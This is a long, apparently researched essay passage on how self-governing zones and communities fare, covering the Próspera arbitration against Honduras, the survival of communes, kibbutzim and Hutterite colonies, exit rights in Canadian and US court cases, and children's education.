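Xiomara Castro became president in January 2022, and in April the government repealed the zone law. The company and two affiliates did not challenge the repeal in Honduran courts. In December they began an arbitration under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*. They filed the case at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body where foreign investors can bring claims against governments. They sought about $10.7 billion, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Honduras threatens withdrawal from investment dispute tribunal over $11 billion claim* puts at around two-thirds of the country's annual budget.

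Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, but the case continued. On September 20 of that year, the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. According to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*, the judges were unanimous on that point but voted only 8 to 7 to void the zones as if the law had never existed.

Honduras argued that the investors should have gone to its own courts before turning to arbitration. The arbitrators rejected this in 2025, reasoning that a local lawsuit would have been futile because the Supreme Court had already upheld the repeal, according to Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras Prospera Inc*. Law360's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026) reports that in 2026 they also refused to decide their jurisdiction separately, because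 they found Honduras's objections too closely tied to the rest of the case. The investors have reduced their claim to about $1.63 billion. One arbitration lawyer expects a ruling in 2028, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026).

Castro's successor, Nasry Asfura, took Honduras back into ICSID to reassure investors, effective August 16, 2026. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) notes that Indigenous and human rights organizations opposed the return. Although Asfura is friendlier to investors than Castro was, he has not restored the zones. On September 21, 2026, the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint for treason against two people connected with Próspera. It alleges that they kept acting as public officials after the 2024 ruling, and that one had just sworn in the other as a "civil prosecutor"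 with powers over tax collection and public order. The company said the next day that it was not a party to the complaint and proposed talks on which rules now apply to it, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). The attorney general has said he is open to a settlement but must enforce the ruling.

### What a host state's promise is worth

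In La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*, Próspera's Brimen argues that the zone law promised a transition of at least ten years after any repeal, and that treaties protect existing investments for 50 years. The company also relies on the constitution's ban on retroactive laws, which exempts only new criminal laws that favor the accused. The constitutional lawyer Juan Carlos Barrientos replies that this ban concerns punishments, and that the Supreme Court may annul an unconstitutional law from its beginning. He points out that nobody has taken the firms' property, but accepts that they have grounds for an international claim if they can prove their losses, because they invested while the law was in force.

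Even if the investors won the arbitration completely, they would probably receive money rather than the restoration of Próspera's courts and regulations. A company can accept money as compensation, but people who had moved there to live by their own law would still lose the reason they came, and the trade agreement would give them no claim unless they had invested. The reduced sum is also only about a tenth of the annual budget that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre used for comparison, so a determined government could decide to pay it.

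Próspera warns that its legal stability is not guaranteed to survive and that anyone who relies on it does so at their own risk. In a partition, the host state would be the framework authority for a zone whose powers it might want back. Romer's foreign guarantor was meant to prevent this, but Honduras never had one. Some regions that gain autonomy in order to prevent a war are protected by a large population that might resist if the government broke its word, but Próspera had no such population.

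This one case cannot show that every such promise will fail, especially since it began badly. Congress had removed judges who stood in its way, and Hondurans who saw this had little reason to feel bound by what it promised next. La Prensa notes that Honduras has had other special economic regimes for more than 50 years, all within the constitution and without comparable controversy. Those regimes did not claim the powers of government that the ZEDEs did. A community that wants only lower taxes may therefore be fairly safe under a host state, but one that wants to live by its own laws needs the powers that a later government is most likely to take back.

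## How long intentional communities last

Since the seventeenth century, Americans have tried out new ways of life in small communities, as Nozick hoped people would. These intentional communities, whose founders chose to live together by shared values, are the closest recorded equivalent to small zones. Historians know roughly when several hundred of them opened and closed.

### Two communities in one village

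Two famous communities occupied the same Indiana village, and one succeeded while the other failed. The success was the Harmony Society, whose members followed the preacher George Rapp from Germany to escape persecution. Thies reports in *The Success of American Communes* that they held property in common except for household gardens, gave up sex even within marriage, and reached 1,000 members in 1817. They shared a religion and a language before they shared any property, and they trusted Rapp to run their affairs. In 1825 they sold the village and moved back to Pennsylvania, where they had first settled. The society lasted about a century and died out because its celibate members left no children to replace them.

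The buyer was Robert Owen, a Welsh mill owner who believed that good surroundings produce good character. He renamed the village New Harmony and invited almost anyone to join, but excluded black people. Some 800 people arrived within months, but too few were skilled farmers or craftsmen. At first they earned credit at the village store for their work. In early 1826 they agreed to own property in common and treat everyone equally, then quarreled over who should govern and who was doing the work. The community split into smaller ones, and Owen gave up in 1827.

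Both groups had the same houses and fields, so the site cannot explain the difference. But they differed in religion, leadership, experience and how they chose members, and two cases are too few to tell which of these mattered.

### How to measure survival

A survival curve shows what share of a set of communities still exists at each age. The yearly dissolution rate is the share of communities that exist at the start of a year but dissolve before it ends. If the rate is always 10%, of 100 new communities, 90 remain after one year, 81 after two and about 35 after ten.

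*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) collects earlier survival figures and adds new ones for modern American communes. The table converts both sets into yearly rates and, for comparison, includes ordinary American congregations, about 1% of which close each year (Duke University, *Only 1 Percent of Religious Congregations Close Each Year, Study Finds*, 2008).

| Group | Observed survival | Yearly dissolution rate | Left after 25 years at that rate |
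|---|---|---|---|
| Secular communes, 1776–1900 | 17% after 10 years | 16% | 1% |
| Religious communes, 1776–1900 | 63% after 10 years | 4.5% | 31% |
| Secular communes, 1995–2000 | 78% over 5 years | 5% | 28% |
| Religious communes, 1995–2000 | 86% over 5 years | 3% | 47% |
| US congregations | | 1% | 78% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it assumes a constant closure rate, and young communities usually close more often than old ones. The modern figures cover only communes that had survived long enough to appear in a 1995 directory, so they do not show that secular communes last longer now than they did in the nineteenth century.

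The gap between religious and secular communes also appears in other samples. In a 2000 study of 200 American communes, the anthropologist Richard Sosis found that secular ones were about four times as likely as religious ones to dissolve in any given year. The nineteenth-century rates in the table differ by a similar factor. In a study of 17 California communes, the religious ones lasted 20 years on average and the secular ones 10.

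### Whether demanding more of members helps

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter thought the explanation lay in what communities asked of their members. In *Commitment and Community* (1972), she compared 30 American communities from the nineteenth century and counted the nine that lasted at least 25 years as successful. The successful ones used more practices that bound people to the group. Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community* lists her six types:

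- *Sacrifice* means giving something up, such as alcohol or sex.
- *Investment* means putting in money or property that a member loses by leaving.
- *Renunciation* means cutting ties with outsiders, and sometimes with one's own family.
- *Communion* means sharing work, meals and rituals.
- *Mortification* means submitting one's private self to the group, for example by confessing faults in public.
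- *Transcendence* means feeling part of something greater, often through an inspiring leader.

All of Kanter's successful communities were religious, however, so the effect of these practices is hard to separate from that of religion in her data. Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019) review further criticisms in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*. Kanter recorded a community as celibate if it had practiced celibacy at any time. A community that lasted 80 years had more chances to adopt such a practice than one that lasted two, so long life may partly explain the number of practices, rather than the reverse. The sociologist John Hall reanalyzed her data in 1988 and found that a shared ethnic background was also associated with strong commitment.

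Strict requirements might help a commune by keeping out free riders. Suppose membership is worth 10 units a year to a believer and 14 to an idler who plans to live off other people's work. The commune bans alcohol and requires plain clothes. The believer thinks God wants this, so the rules are a burden of only 4 units to her, but they are a burden of 15 to the idler. She joins and he stays away, without anyone having to find out who is sincere. Economists and biologists call such a requirement a costly signal, because it shows commitment in a way that is hard to fake.

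*Why aren't we all hutterites?* (Sosis, 2003) uses a model to work out how demanding a ritual must be to keep free riders away. It also suggests that private prayer, though it doesn't prove commitment to others, may strengthen the belief that makes public requirements easier to bear.

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Bressler tested the theory on 83 nineteenth-century American communes. They counted the constraints and rituals each one imposed, such as uniform clothing, abstinence from alcohol, limits on contact with outsiders and the surrender of possessions. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements made no difference to how long secular communes lasted.

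One possible explanation is that a secular rule may be as hard on a sincere member as on an idler, so it deters both. A socialist who gives up coffee for the commune may start to wonder whether the sacrifice is worth it, and she can judge that from her daily life, whereas a believer who expects her reward in heaven cannot. If so, copying monastic rules would not be enough to make a secular zone last. One objection to the result is that long-lived communities had more time to add requirements and left more documents in which historians could find them.

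Communities that share too much may not last as long. Thies studied 281 communes that Americans started between 1683 and 1937, and found that both commitment and some private property helped communes last. Rapp's followers, for example, had their own gardens. At Ephrata, a German religious settlement in Pennsylvania, a celibate order lived communally while other believers owned farms and businesses around it.

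### Communes since the 1990s

Bader and his co-authors followed communes listed in the 1995 directory of the Fellowship for Intentional Community, an association of such groups. By 2000, 85 of the 454 communes they could trace had disbanded, which is 19%, or about 4% a year. They could not find another 96. If all of those had closed, the rate would be nearly 8% a year.

Religious communes survived more often in this sample too, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Bader and colleagues accounted for other characteristics in the 233 communes with complete information. Three characteristics predicted survival. Communes that owned all their land had about 2.5 times the odds of surviving (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of closing). Doubling the number of members raised the odds by about 39%, and each additional year of the commune's age raised them by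 8%.

Bader and colleagues conclude that religion has no simple, direct effect on whether communes survive. But they estimated that the odds of survival were about 1.5 times as high for religious communes as for nonreligious ones, and a sample of 233 is too small to rule out an effect of that size. Controlling for age may also hide part of religion's effect. The religious communes were about three and a half years older on average, and if religion had helped them reach that age, that benefit would appear as an effect of age.

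The modern data provide little evidence that demanding communes last longer. Joining fees, shared income, shared meals and a rural location did not significantly affect survival. But these demands are mild compared with celibacy, and the directory leaves out monasteries and the Hutterites, a Christian group with strict communal rules.

Harsh requirements have become rare. Rubin and colleagues surveyed 215 present-day communities, mostly in North America, and only a handful made members hand over all their property or give up alcohol. The average community was almost 19 years old. To measure success by something other than age, they asked how satisfied each community was with how it made decisions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Communities where members had equal power and no leader scored about 0.9 points higher, other things being equal. Age, shared religion and the number of membership requirements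 made no significant difference.

Usually only one person answered for each community, and people who had left in disgust could not answer. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what makes members happy, but it does give a reason not to assume that members of an old community are content. The sociologist Mark Chaves, who helped measure how often congregations close, similarly doubted that their low closure rate meant they were healthy.

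### Equal pay on the kibbutz

Jewish settlers founded the first kibbutz near the Sea of Galilee in 1910. Abramitzky (2011) explains in *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off* that the founders hoped to create a new kind of human being who cared more about the group than about herself. Members shared income equally, owned no private property, ate in a common dining hall and hardly used cash.

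Economists expect three problems when a community shares income equally. Members may free ride, since working harder brings them no extra pay. The most productive members have a reason to leave, since they can earn more elsewhere. And people who would earn little elsewhere have a reason to apply, so a kibbutz needs to screen newcomers. Yet Abramitzky, in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, describes a movement that thrived for much of the twentieth century.

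Part of his explanation is that members could not take a share of the kibbutz with them when they left. In an invented example, four of ten members produce 16 units each and the other six produce 6 each. Each could earn as much in the city as they produce on the kibbutz, where they split the output equally and get 10 each. The kibbutz also has houses, a school and a swimming pool, which are worth 7 to each member who lives there. The productive members stay because they get 17 in total, compared with 16 in the city.

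Now suppose the kibbutz falls into debt and its facilities decline until they are worth only 3 to each member. Under equal sharing, the four productive members now get 13 each, so they leave for the city. The other six are left with the 6 they each produce plus the facilities, or 9 each. They would have done better to abandon equal sharing and pay the productive members 13.5 each. With the facilities, those four would have had 16.5 each and stayed, and the other six would have had about 10.7 each.

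In the 1980s, a debt crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, used these differences to study what holds an equal community together. Productive members were the most likely to leave, and members of richer kibbutzim were less likely to leave. Many kibbutzim responded to the crisis by paying members unequally. Some made small changes, while others became much like ordinary neighborhoods. The comparison is informative because the crisis was unexpected, though kibbutzim with poor managers may also have borrowed the most.

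Most of the kibbutzim that introduced unequal pay did not close. They would count as survivors in a record of only opening and closing dates, although they had given up their founding principle. A partition of resources could similarly keep all its boundaries while the groups within them lose most of their original values.

### Why Hutterite colonies divide

The Hutterites have kept common property for much longer. They began in Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic, in the sixteenth century, and since the 1870s they have lived on large farms on the North American plains. The colony owns the land, machines and houses. Elected managers run each part of the farm and assign work, and members receive food, clothing and housing instead of wages. Nearly all members are born to Hutterite parents and join fully through baptism as young adults, so a colony depends much more on keeping its own children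 than on attracting converts.

A colony usually prepares to divide when it approaches 120 to 150 people. It saves for years, buys land and puts up buildings for a daughter colony. The members then form two groups balanced by age and skill, and often draw lots to decide which group moves.

Hutterite colonies divide partly because a farm has only so many responsible jobs, which grown men traditionally hold. If there are 15 such jobs, a colony of 75 people with 15 grown men has one for each of them. In a colony of 150 with 30 grown men, half will spend their lives working under someone else. Extended families may also form rival factions, and shirking is harder to notice in a large colony. In Nozick's model, no community is stable if people always gain by joining a larger one, but Hutterites stop gaining well before their colonies become towns.

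Hutterite colonies need a steady supply of land to keep splitting as they grow. In the mid-twentieth century, the Hutterite population grew by about 4% a year, fast enough for a colony of 75 to reach 150 in about 18 years. A colony on the plains can buy a farm from a neighbor, but a group confined to a zone with a fixed share of territory could only divide the land it already had. Each split would leave the daughter colonies with less land unless the group had fewer children.

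### What the records leave out

Most founders of these communities gave up their homes and jobs to live by an idea, and some crossed an ocean. If a partition assigned everyone to a zone, most residents would be less committed than those founders were. But some communes failed because their founders were restless or quarrelsome, and ordinary people might do better.

The records also over-represent groups that became well known. Six friends who shared a farm for one winter probably left no trace, so the true dissolution rates of new communities are likely higher than those in the historical samples. Modern lists leave out communities that don't want to be listed. By one estimate, 700 American communes refused a place in the Fellowship's directory, often because they wanted no publicity or no new members.

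Intentional communities have also depended on the states around them. Courts protected the Harmony Society's title to its land, and an army protected the kibbutzim. Outsiders bought what communities produced and took in people who left. Ephrata lost this protection during the Revolutionary War, when the army used its buildings as a hospital. Typhoid broke out, and the aging order never recovered. Separate zones in space could not count on such help unless the framework authority supplied it.

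A community that closes after a short time has not always failed. The Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017) asks whether longevity alone should define success. People may found a commune in their twenties, learn what they wanted to learn and leave without regret, and if they can leave easily, the right of exit has worked.

Some groups abandon communal living but keep their other values. Pitzer (2019), in *Bibliography of the Theory of Developmental Communalism*, notes that a movement may grow while its communes become unnecessary. In 1932 the religious communities at Amana, Iowa, turned their common property into a company with shares but kept their church.

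### Which failures greater wealth would prevent

Ample resources would have saved some communities. Red Mountain, in California, closed after four years when somebody sold the land it occupied. A group with its own territory would not have this problem. In Bader's data, communities that owned their land lasted longer, which suggests that the danger is common, although owning land may also be a sign of sound finances. Debt would no longer force a kibbutz to choose between paying members equally and keeping its best workers. If machines did most of the work, free riding would matter less and a skilled member would gain little by leaving for a higher wage.

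Wealth would not have solved every community's problems. Earth Family Farm and Ecovillage, a Colorado commune with 50 acres, lasted 11 years. In reply to Bader's questionnaire, it blamed its end on poor leadership, constant turnover, and having no way to settle conflicts. New Harmony had a rich patron and a finished village, but its members still could not agree on how to govern it. Rapp's followers prospered but died out because they believed in celibacy. Members can also lose their faith or fall out with a leader's successor, however much they own.

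Wealth might also keep people in communities they would rather leave, depending on who holds it. The facilities of a rich kibbutz kept people there because anyone who left lost the use of them. A partition that gave resources to each group would have the same effect. If each person instead held a share she could take with her, she could leave at any time without becoming poor. Communities would then depend on members' wish to stay, and many might last no longer than the communes in these records.

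## Leaving a community, and raising children in one: court cases and retention records

Nearly every design for a partition relies on the right of exit, so it matters whether people who leave can take a share with them. Nozick and Alexander accept even very strict communities as long as people can leave. If people cannot leave in practice, their only protection is whatever minimum the framework authority enforces in every zone.

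### What a right to leave requires

In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), the political theorist William Galston lists what a person needs, besides not being stopped, to be free to leave a community. She must know that other ways of life exist, be able to judge them, not have been brainwashed, and have the skills to take part in at least one of them. The cases below suggest that she also needs some property she can take with her and a place that will admit her.

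Kukathas, who counts people as free to leave however much they would lose, requires much less. He conceded in a 1992 article that the freedom to leave means little unless a wider society is willing to take people in. But he does not require that people ever consider leaving. He describes Fatima, the wife of a Malay fisherman, who has never thought of living any other way. He considers her free in the sense that matters to him, because nobody makes her act against her conscience.

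Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, replied to Kukathas and others in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002). She argued that the people who most need to leave a patriarchal group are often the least able to. Such groups tend to give girls less schooling than boys, marry them young and teach them that their place is to obey. A woman raised this way may have children and no way to earn a living by the time she wants to leave, or she may be unable to imagine leaving. Okin also thought leaving was the wrong remedy for many women. A woman who loves her religion and family may want fairer treatment within them, and leaving would require her to give them up.

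In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished three kinds of cost that people bear when they leave a group, in order to decide which ones the state should reduce. Intrinsic costs, such as an excommunicated Catholic's loss of the sacraments, are ones no government could undo. Associative costs come from other people's free choices. Her old friends may refuse to eat with her, for example, and they have a right to. External costs include losing her job because her employer objects to her change of religion. Barry thought the state should prevent groups from imposing excessive external costs.

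Kukathas's worry that such a state could remake communities it dislikes is serious, but it does not follow that the state can stay neutral by doing nothing. When a member leaves and claims part of the farm, a court has to enforce either her claim or the community's.

### When the critics go first

Leaving can also change the community for those who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a declining organization can either leave or use "voice", which means complaining and pressing for change. Those who care most about the decline are often the first to leave, so the organization loses the members who would have complained the loudest.

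Suppose a community of 100 adults votes on whether its children may attend high school, with 45 in favor and 55 against. The reformers need to persuade six opponents. If the 15 most committed reformers move away first, the vote is 30 to 55, and the remaining reformers need to persuade 13. The community has become stricter although nobody in it has changed their mind. The adults who stay may be happier with this, but children born there afterwards will grow up with fewer dissenters.

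Departures do not always weaken reform. They may help a bad government survive if people leave steadily, but they may bring it down if many leave at once. Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993 to explain the collapse of East Germany. For decades, emigration to the West had removed many of the government's potential opponents. In 1989, however, so many people left at once that those who remained took to the streets.

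### Hutterites who left without a share

Canadian courts have had to decide what a person may take out of a community that owns everything in common. In the 1960s, a Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled members who had joined the Radio Church of God, an American church. The men asked the courts for a share of the assets they had worked to build up. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused because the men had signed articles giving all property to the colony and could not remain members after leaving its church.

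Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, reasoning that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion, so a church may not make rules that take this freedom away from its members. A man who has never lived anywhere else and must give up everything he has worked for can hardly change his faith. The majority treated the articles as an agreement between adults, but most Hutterites accept them after growing up in a colony and before they own anything.

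In a later tax case involving another colony, the judge, Thurlow, applied *Hofer v. Hofer* and held that members were entitled only to their subsistence and had no claim to the farm's profits, which leaves a member little to save. According to Esau, in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*, a Hutterite who leaves or is expelled takes only his skills, unless the colony chooses to give him something.

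He may also lose his family. Longhofer explains in *All Things in Common?* that Hutterite couples promise at their wedding to put the community's interests above the family's. If the church sends a husband or wife away for breaking its law, the vows require the spouse and children to stay. In Barry's terms, the loss of the farm is an external cost that a court could reduce by awarding money, but no award could make up for the loss of his family.

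Giving every leaver an equal share would cause a different problem. If ten adults leave a colony with 50 adults and $10 million in land, barns and machinery, the colony must pay them $2 million and may have to sell fields or go into debt. Life there gets worse, so more people leave and claim their shares. The debts of the kibbutzim had a similar effect when their most productive members left. A fixed payment for each year of work would threaten the colony less, and the framework authority could pay it from a common fund. The colony would then survive the departures, and members who disagreed with it would have money to leave.

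### A hog feeder and a fair hearing

The second major Hutterite case began with a dispute over a hog feeder. Daniel Hofer Sr., of the Lakeside colony in Manitoba, claimed to have invented its mechanism, but another colony had patented a similar feeder. When his own colony told him to stop making his, he refused. At a meeting, members then proposed that he eat and worship apart from the others. When he rejected this punishment, they told him he had expelled himself. The colony asked the courts to remove him and six supporters, three of them young people who had not yet become members.

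In *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled six to one for Hofer. The majority considered whether the colony had followed its own rules and the principles of natural justice, not whether he deserved expulsion. Those principles entitle a person to notice of what a meeting will decide about him, a chance to answer and an unbiased tribunal. The colony had not given Hofer proper notice and had given his supporters none. Justice Beverley McLachlin dissented because she thought that Hofer had chosen to leave, knowing the consequences, and that the colony had therefore made no decision that required notice.

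Esau recounts that the colony then gave proper notice and expelled the group again, and that a Manitoba court upheld the expulsions in 1994. The fair procedure gave the former members time and a hearing, but they received no share of the assets to help them afford leaving, although they had lived on the colony all their lives.

Even the right to a hearing depends on having something at stake that the law recognizes. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled unanimously against Randy Wall, whom a congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses had expelled, holding that courts may not decide a religious group's rules (The Catholic Register, *Supreme court ruling a boost for religious freedom*, 2018). The judges reasoned that judicial review concerns the legality of state decisions (Canadian Lawyer, *SCC says courts can't decide procedural fairness of religious organizations*). Wall, a real estate agent,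 complained that he had lost clients from the congregation, but he had no legal right to their business, whereas the Lakeside members had a contractual right to live on the colony. This fits Barry's view that people may withdraw their company from someone who leaves. It is harder to accept in a zone where everyone belongs to the same church, because everyone a former member could trade with or work for may then refuse to deal with them.

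### Who keeps the property when a whole group splits

Sometimes half of a community wants to leave together. After the Lakeside judgment, the Hutterite branch that included nearly all the Manitoba colonies split over whether its senior elder had lost a vote of confidence. About a hundred colonies divided almost evenly between the two sides, and some were divided internally.

Canadian courts usually settle such disputes by asking what purpose the church originally held its property for, and they award all of it to whichever side still fits that purpose. Esau cites an Ontario judge who suggested in 1867 that a single member faithful to the original terms could keep a church from everyone else, including the man who had donated the land. American courts refused to decide two similar Hutterite disputes because they would have had to rule on a religious question. In Manitoba, the leaders of the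 two sides eventually agreed to divide the assets at the disputed colonies in proportion to each side's numbers.

A partition would need a rule, set in advance, for who keeps a zone's resources when its members split. If the resources stay with those who follow the zone's original purpose, its founders can bind their descendants forever, and people whose idealized values change will have to leave with nothing. If the resources are divided in proportion to numbers, any faction can take some out of the zone by seceding, but a minority does not have to choose between its convictions and its home.

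### Amish children and school

Hofer was an adult when he quarreled with his colony. Children cannot choose the community that educates them, and their education affects whether they can leave it. The best-known case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Three Amish and Mennonite fathers refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin required attendance until age 16. The Amish, who live by a strict church discipline and limit their use of modern technology, believed that high school would draw their children away from God. A court fined each father five dollars.

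In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that one or two more years of school would do little for children whose parents were already training them to farm and keep house. He saw no evidence that those who left the Amish became a burden on society, and thought their habits of hard work would help them find jobs. Justice Byron White agreed with the result because so few years were in question, but he thought a state has a legitimate interest in preparing children for a life they might choose over their parents'.

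Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. Of the three children, only Frieda Yoder had testified that her own religion led her to oppose high school. Douglas would have sent the other two families' cases back so that a court could ask the children. He wrote that a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut might have to break with the Amish to do it. Burger replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and that nobody had shown any conflict between them and their children. Asking the children would be an imperfect safeguard, since a teenager may find it hard to reveal such a conflict in court.

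People who discover as adults that they lack an education have little remedy. In Quebec, Yochonon Lowen and Clara Wasserstein, who had left a strict Hasidic Jewish community, asked a court to declare that the province had failed to ensure they learned enough to live outside the community. In 2020 the judge declined to make the declaration because Quebec had already changed its laws.

### The right to an open future

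The philosopher Joel Feinberg generalized Douglas's concern in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). A child cannot yet exercise some adult rights, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation, but other people can violate them in advance by making sure that she never has the choice. Feinberg said that adults hold such rights in trust for her. He wanted education to send children into adult life with as many opportunities as possible.

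One objection is that every upbringing closes some futures. A girl who practices the violin for four hours a day will probably never be a gymnast. The philosopher Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that trying to keep every option open also has a drawback, because a child who samples a little of everything may never know any way of life from the inside. The Amish could also argue that a suburban childhood makes it almost impossible to become Amish, since very few outsiders have ever joined and stayed.

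Feinberg knew that parents could not be neutral. His principle is easier to defend as a minimum standard for a child's education than as an instruction to count the futures left open to the child. Reading, arithmetic, a widely spoken language and some knowledge of how other people live are useful in almost every future, including the one the parents hope for. The violinist who quits at 20 can train for something else much more easily than a man who cannot read the language of the nearest city.

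Even this minimum favors some communities over others. If a group believes that knowledge of the outside world corrupts a child's soul, parents in that group will see the lesson that protects their child's future as harmful to her. A framework authority that enforces the minimum therefore cannot claim that the minimum is consistent with every group's idealized values.

### A compulsory lesson about other communities

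Nozick saw this conflict and did not resolve it. He wrote that children must in some way learn what alternatives the world offers, but noted that their community might not want them to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He was much firmer that nobody may require adults to complete an information program or a waiting period before joining a community. Adults may even sign away their freedom to leave. If they all did so, Nozick noted, the voluntary framework would stop operating until the next generation came of age. His framework therefore depends on each generation reaching adulthood free of its parents' contracts, and it would have little value if the new adults didn't know they had a choice.

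In the version of his essay on Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander recognizes that a free ticket out may not be enough for a mistreated child, who may not know she can leave or may feel that leaving would betray her family. In his scheme, a UniGov representative therefore teaches every child about the other colonies and how to leave, whatever else she studies.

Alexander calls this a practical but imperfect solution. He does not say at what age a child may leave without her parents' consent, or whether shunning counts as coercion. If it does, UniGov would be in conflict with every community that refuses to eat with people who have left. If it does not, a child who uses the free ticket may lose contact with everyone she knows.

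A recent American case shows how strongly parents may resist such a class. In 2022 the public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters for young children. When the schools stopped letting parents withdraw their children from these lessons, Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the schools had to notify the parents in advance and excuse their children while the case continued. Justice Samuel Alito, relying heavily on *Yoder*, reasoned that lessons presenting a moral view as correct to young children could undermine the religious upbringing their parents wanted for them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that hearing about other people's lives does not force anyone to give up a belief, and that public schools exist partly to introduce children to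 a varied society.

UniGov's class would go further than the storybooks, since no private school or home lesson could replace it. If parents could withdraw their children, the class would mostly reach children who already knew about the alternatives. If parents could not, UniGov would be teaching children things their parents consider harmful, and whoever wrote its "non-brainwashed" account of the world would have great influence over all the colonies. UniGov could limit this power by teaching only that other places exist, how to get there and what the law guarantees on arrival, and letting each community argue that its own way is best.

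### How many children stay

The share of Amish and Hutterite children who stay is a natural measure of how well these communities suit the people born into them. People raised Amish become members only if they choose to be baptized, usually between about 18 and 22. Those who decline can often stay on good terms with their families, but someone who leaves after baptism faces shunning.

Recent estimates are that the Amish as a whole keep about 85% or more of their children, but the figure varies between groups. In *An Amish Paradox* (2010), Charles Hurst and David McConnell compared groups around Holmes County, Ohio. The strict Andy Weaver Amish kept well over 90% of their children and the larger Old Order about 85%. The New Order, which allows more technology and puts more weight on personal faith, kept around 60%.

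Retention has also risen over time in the Amish settlement around Geauga County, Ohio. Lawrence Greksa and Jill Korbin found that roughly 30% of people born in the 1920s did not stay Amish, compared with about 5% of those born in the 1960s. Among the Hutterites, retention has fallen. Very few left before 1950, and most of those were young men. By the early twenty-first century, permanent departures had risen to between 10% and 15%, by rough estimates, and many others had left for a time and come back.

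None of these numbers measures how many people are content. Suppose two communities each have 100 young adults. In the first, people lose nothing by leaving, and the 15 who would rather live elsewhere go. In the second, 50 would rather live elsewhere. Moving would gain one of them 1 unit, the next 2, and so on up to 50, but each would lose 35 units by leaving. Only the 15 who would gain more than 35 go. Both communities keep 85%, but 35 of those who stay in the second would leave if they lost nothing by it.

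The rise among the Amish is ambiguous in the same way. Over the twentieth century, many Amish moved from farming into workshops and small businesses, which let young people earn a good living without leaving the church. In the same period, their children moved from public schools into Amish ones. In a 1994 study of an Indiana settlement, Thomas Meyers found that those who had attended public school were more likely to leave. Amish schools may have made children more attached to their community or less able to live outside it, and families who chose public schools may already have been less committed.

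Changing the cost of leaving could show more about why people stay. If a framework authority began paying leavers a modest sum and hardly anyone left, high retention would be good evidence of satisfaction. If many people suddenly left, that would suggest they had been dissatisfied. Even if few left, the evidence would be limited, because people who grew up in a community acquired many of their preferences there.

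### Minds designed to stay

Upbringing shapes what people want but does not fully determine it. The Amish try hard to raise children who will stay Amish, and some leave anyway. A community that could design its members' minds might not lose any.

Nozick banned such inhabitants from his thought experiment, but his rule only stops a creator from giving people a past that she knows would make them want to stay. If she could not foresee that a history would produce contented slaves, she has not broken the rule, because she could not have exploited that history. In a real partition, this would excuse a zone that created such minds by accident and then benefited from them. The rule would be too strict for ordinary families, since it would condemn parents who knew that a religious education was very likely to succeed. Nozick also wrote that utopian writers rely on molding the young, and he thought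 their utopias should be for people recognizably like our grandchildren, whom a short and pleasant history could connect to us.

Philosophers disagree about whether designing a mind to be contented can wrong it. Steve Petersen argues in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that it may be permissible to create an artificial person who loves doing laundry, because she would be pursuing her own deepest desires and would not have existed without that design. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply, in a 2020 paper on the design of AI with rights, that a being with the moral status of a human should have enough self-respect to value its own interests, and the freedom to explore other values. On their view, her makers wrong her if they leave her unable to question what they built her to want.

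Their standard suits a partition better than Nozick's because it permits strong attachments but requires the ability to reconsider them. It is hard to test, because makers could build a mind that weighs the alternatives carefully and always decides to stay. An inspector would have trouble telling this mind from a person who loves her home. Asking what the mind would value after ideal reflection may not help, because it would start from the values its makers gave it and, if there are no independent moral facts, reflect by a procedure that those values recommend. A zone of such minds would have perfect retention and no complaints, so the framework authority would have to regulate which minds people may create.

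## Separate laws without separate territory: millets, personal law and power-sharing

A Hutterite who leaves his colony needs a new home. If laws applied to people instead of places, he could live under a different law without moving. Personal law of this kind and power-sharing both suit groups that live too mixed together for a border to separate them. Several countries already have personal law for family matters, and some governments share power among such groups.

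### What Ottoman Christians and Jews ran for themselves

The best-known example is the Ottoman Empire, which lasted from about 1300 until after the First World War. In the traditional account, after Sultan Mehmed II conquered Constantinople in 1453, he put the empire's Orthodox Christians, Armenians and Jews each under their own religious leader in the city. Each community, or *millet*, then taxed and judged its own members. *Burying the Millet System* (Ueno, 2025) traces this account to 1937.

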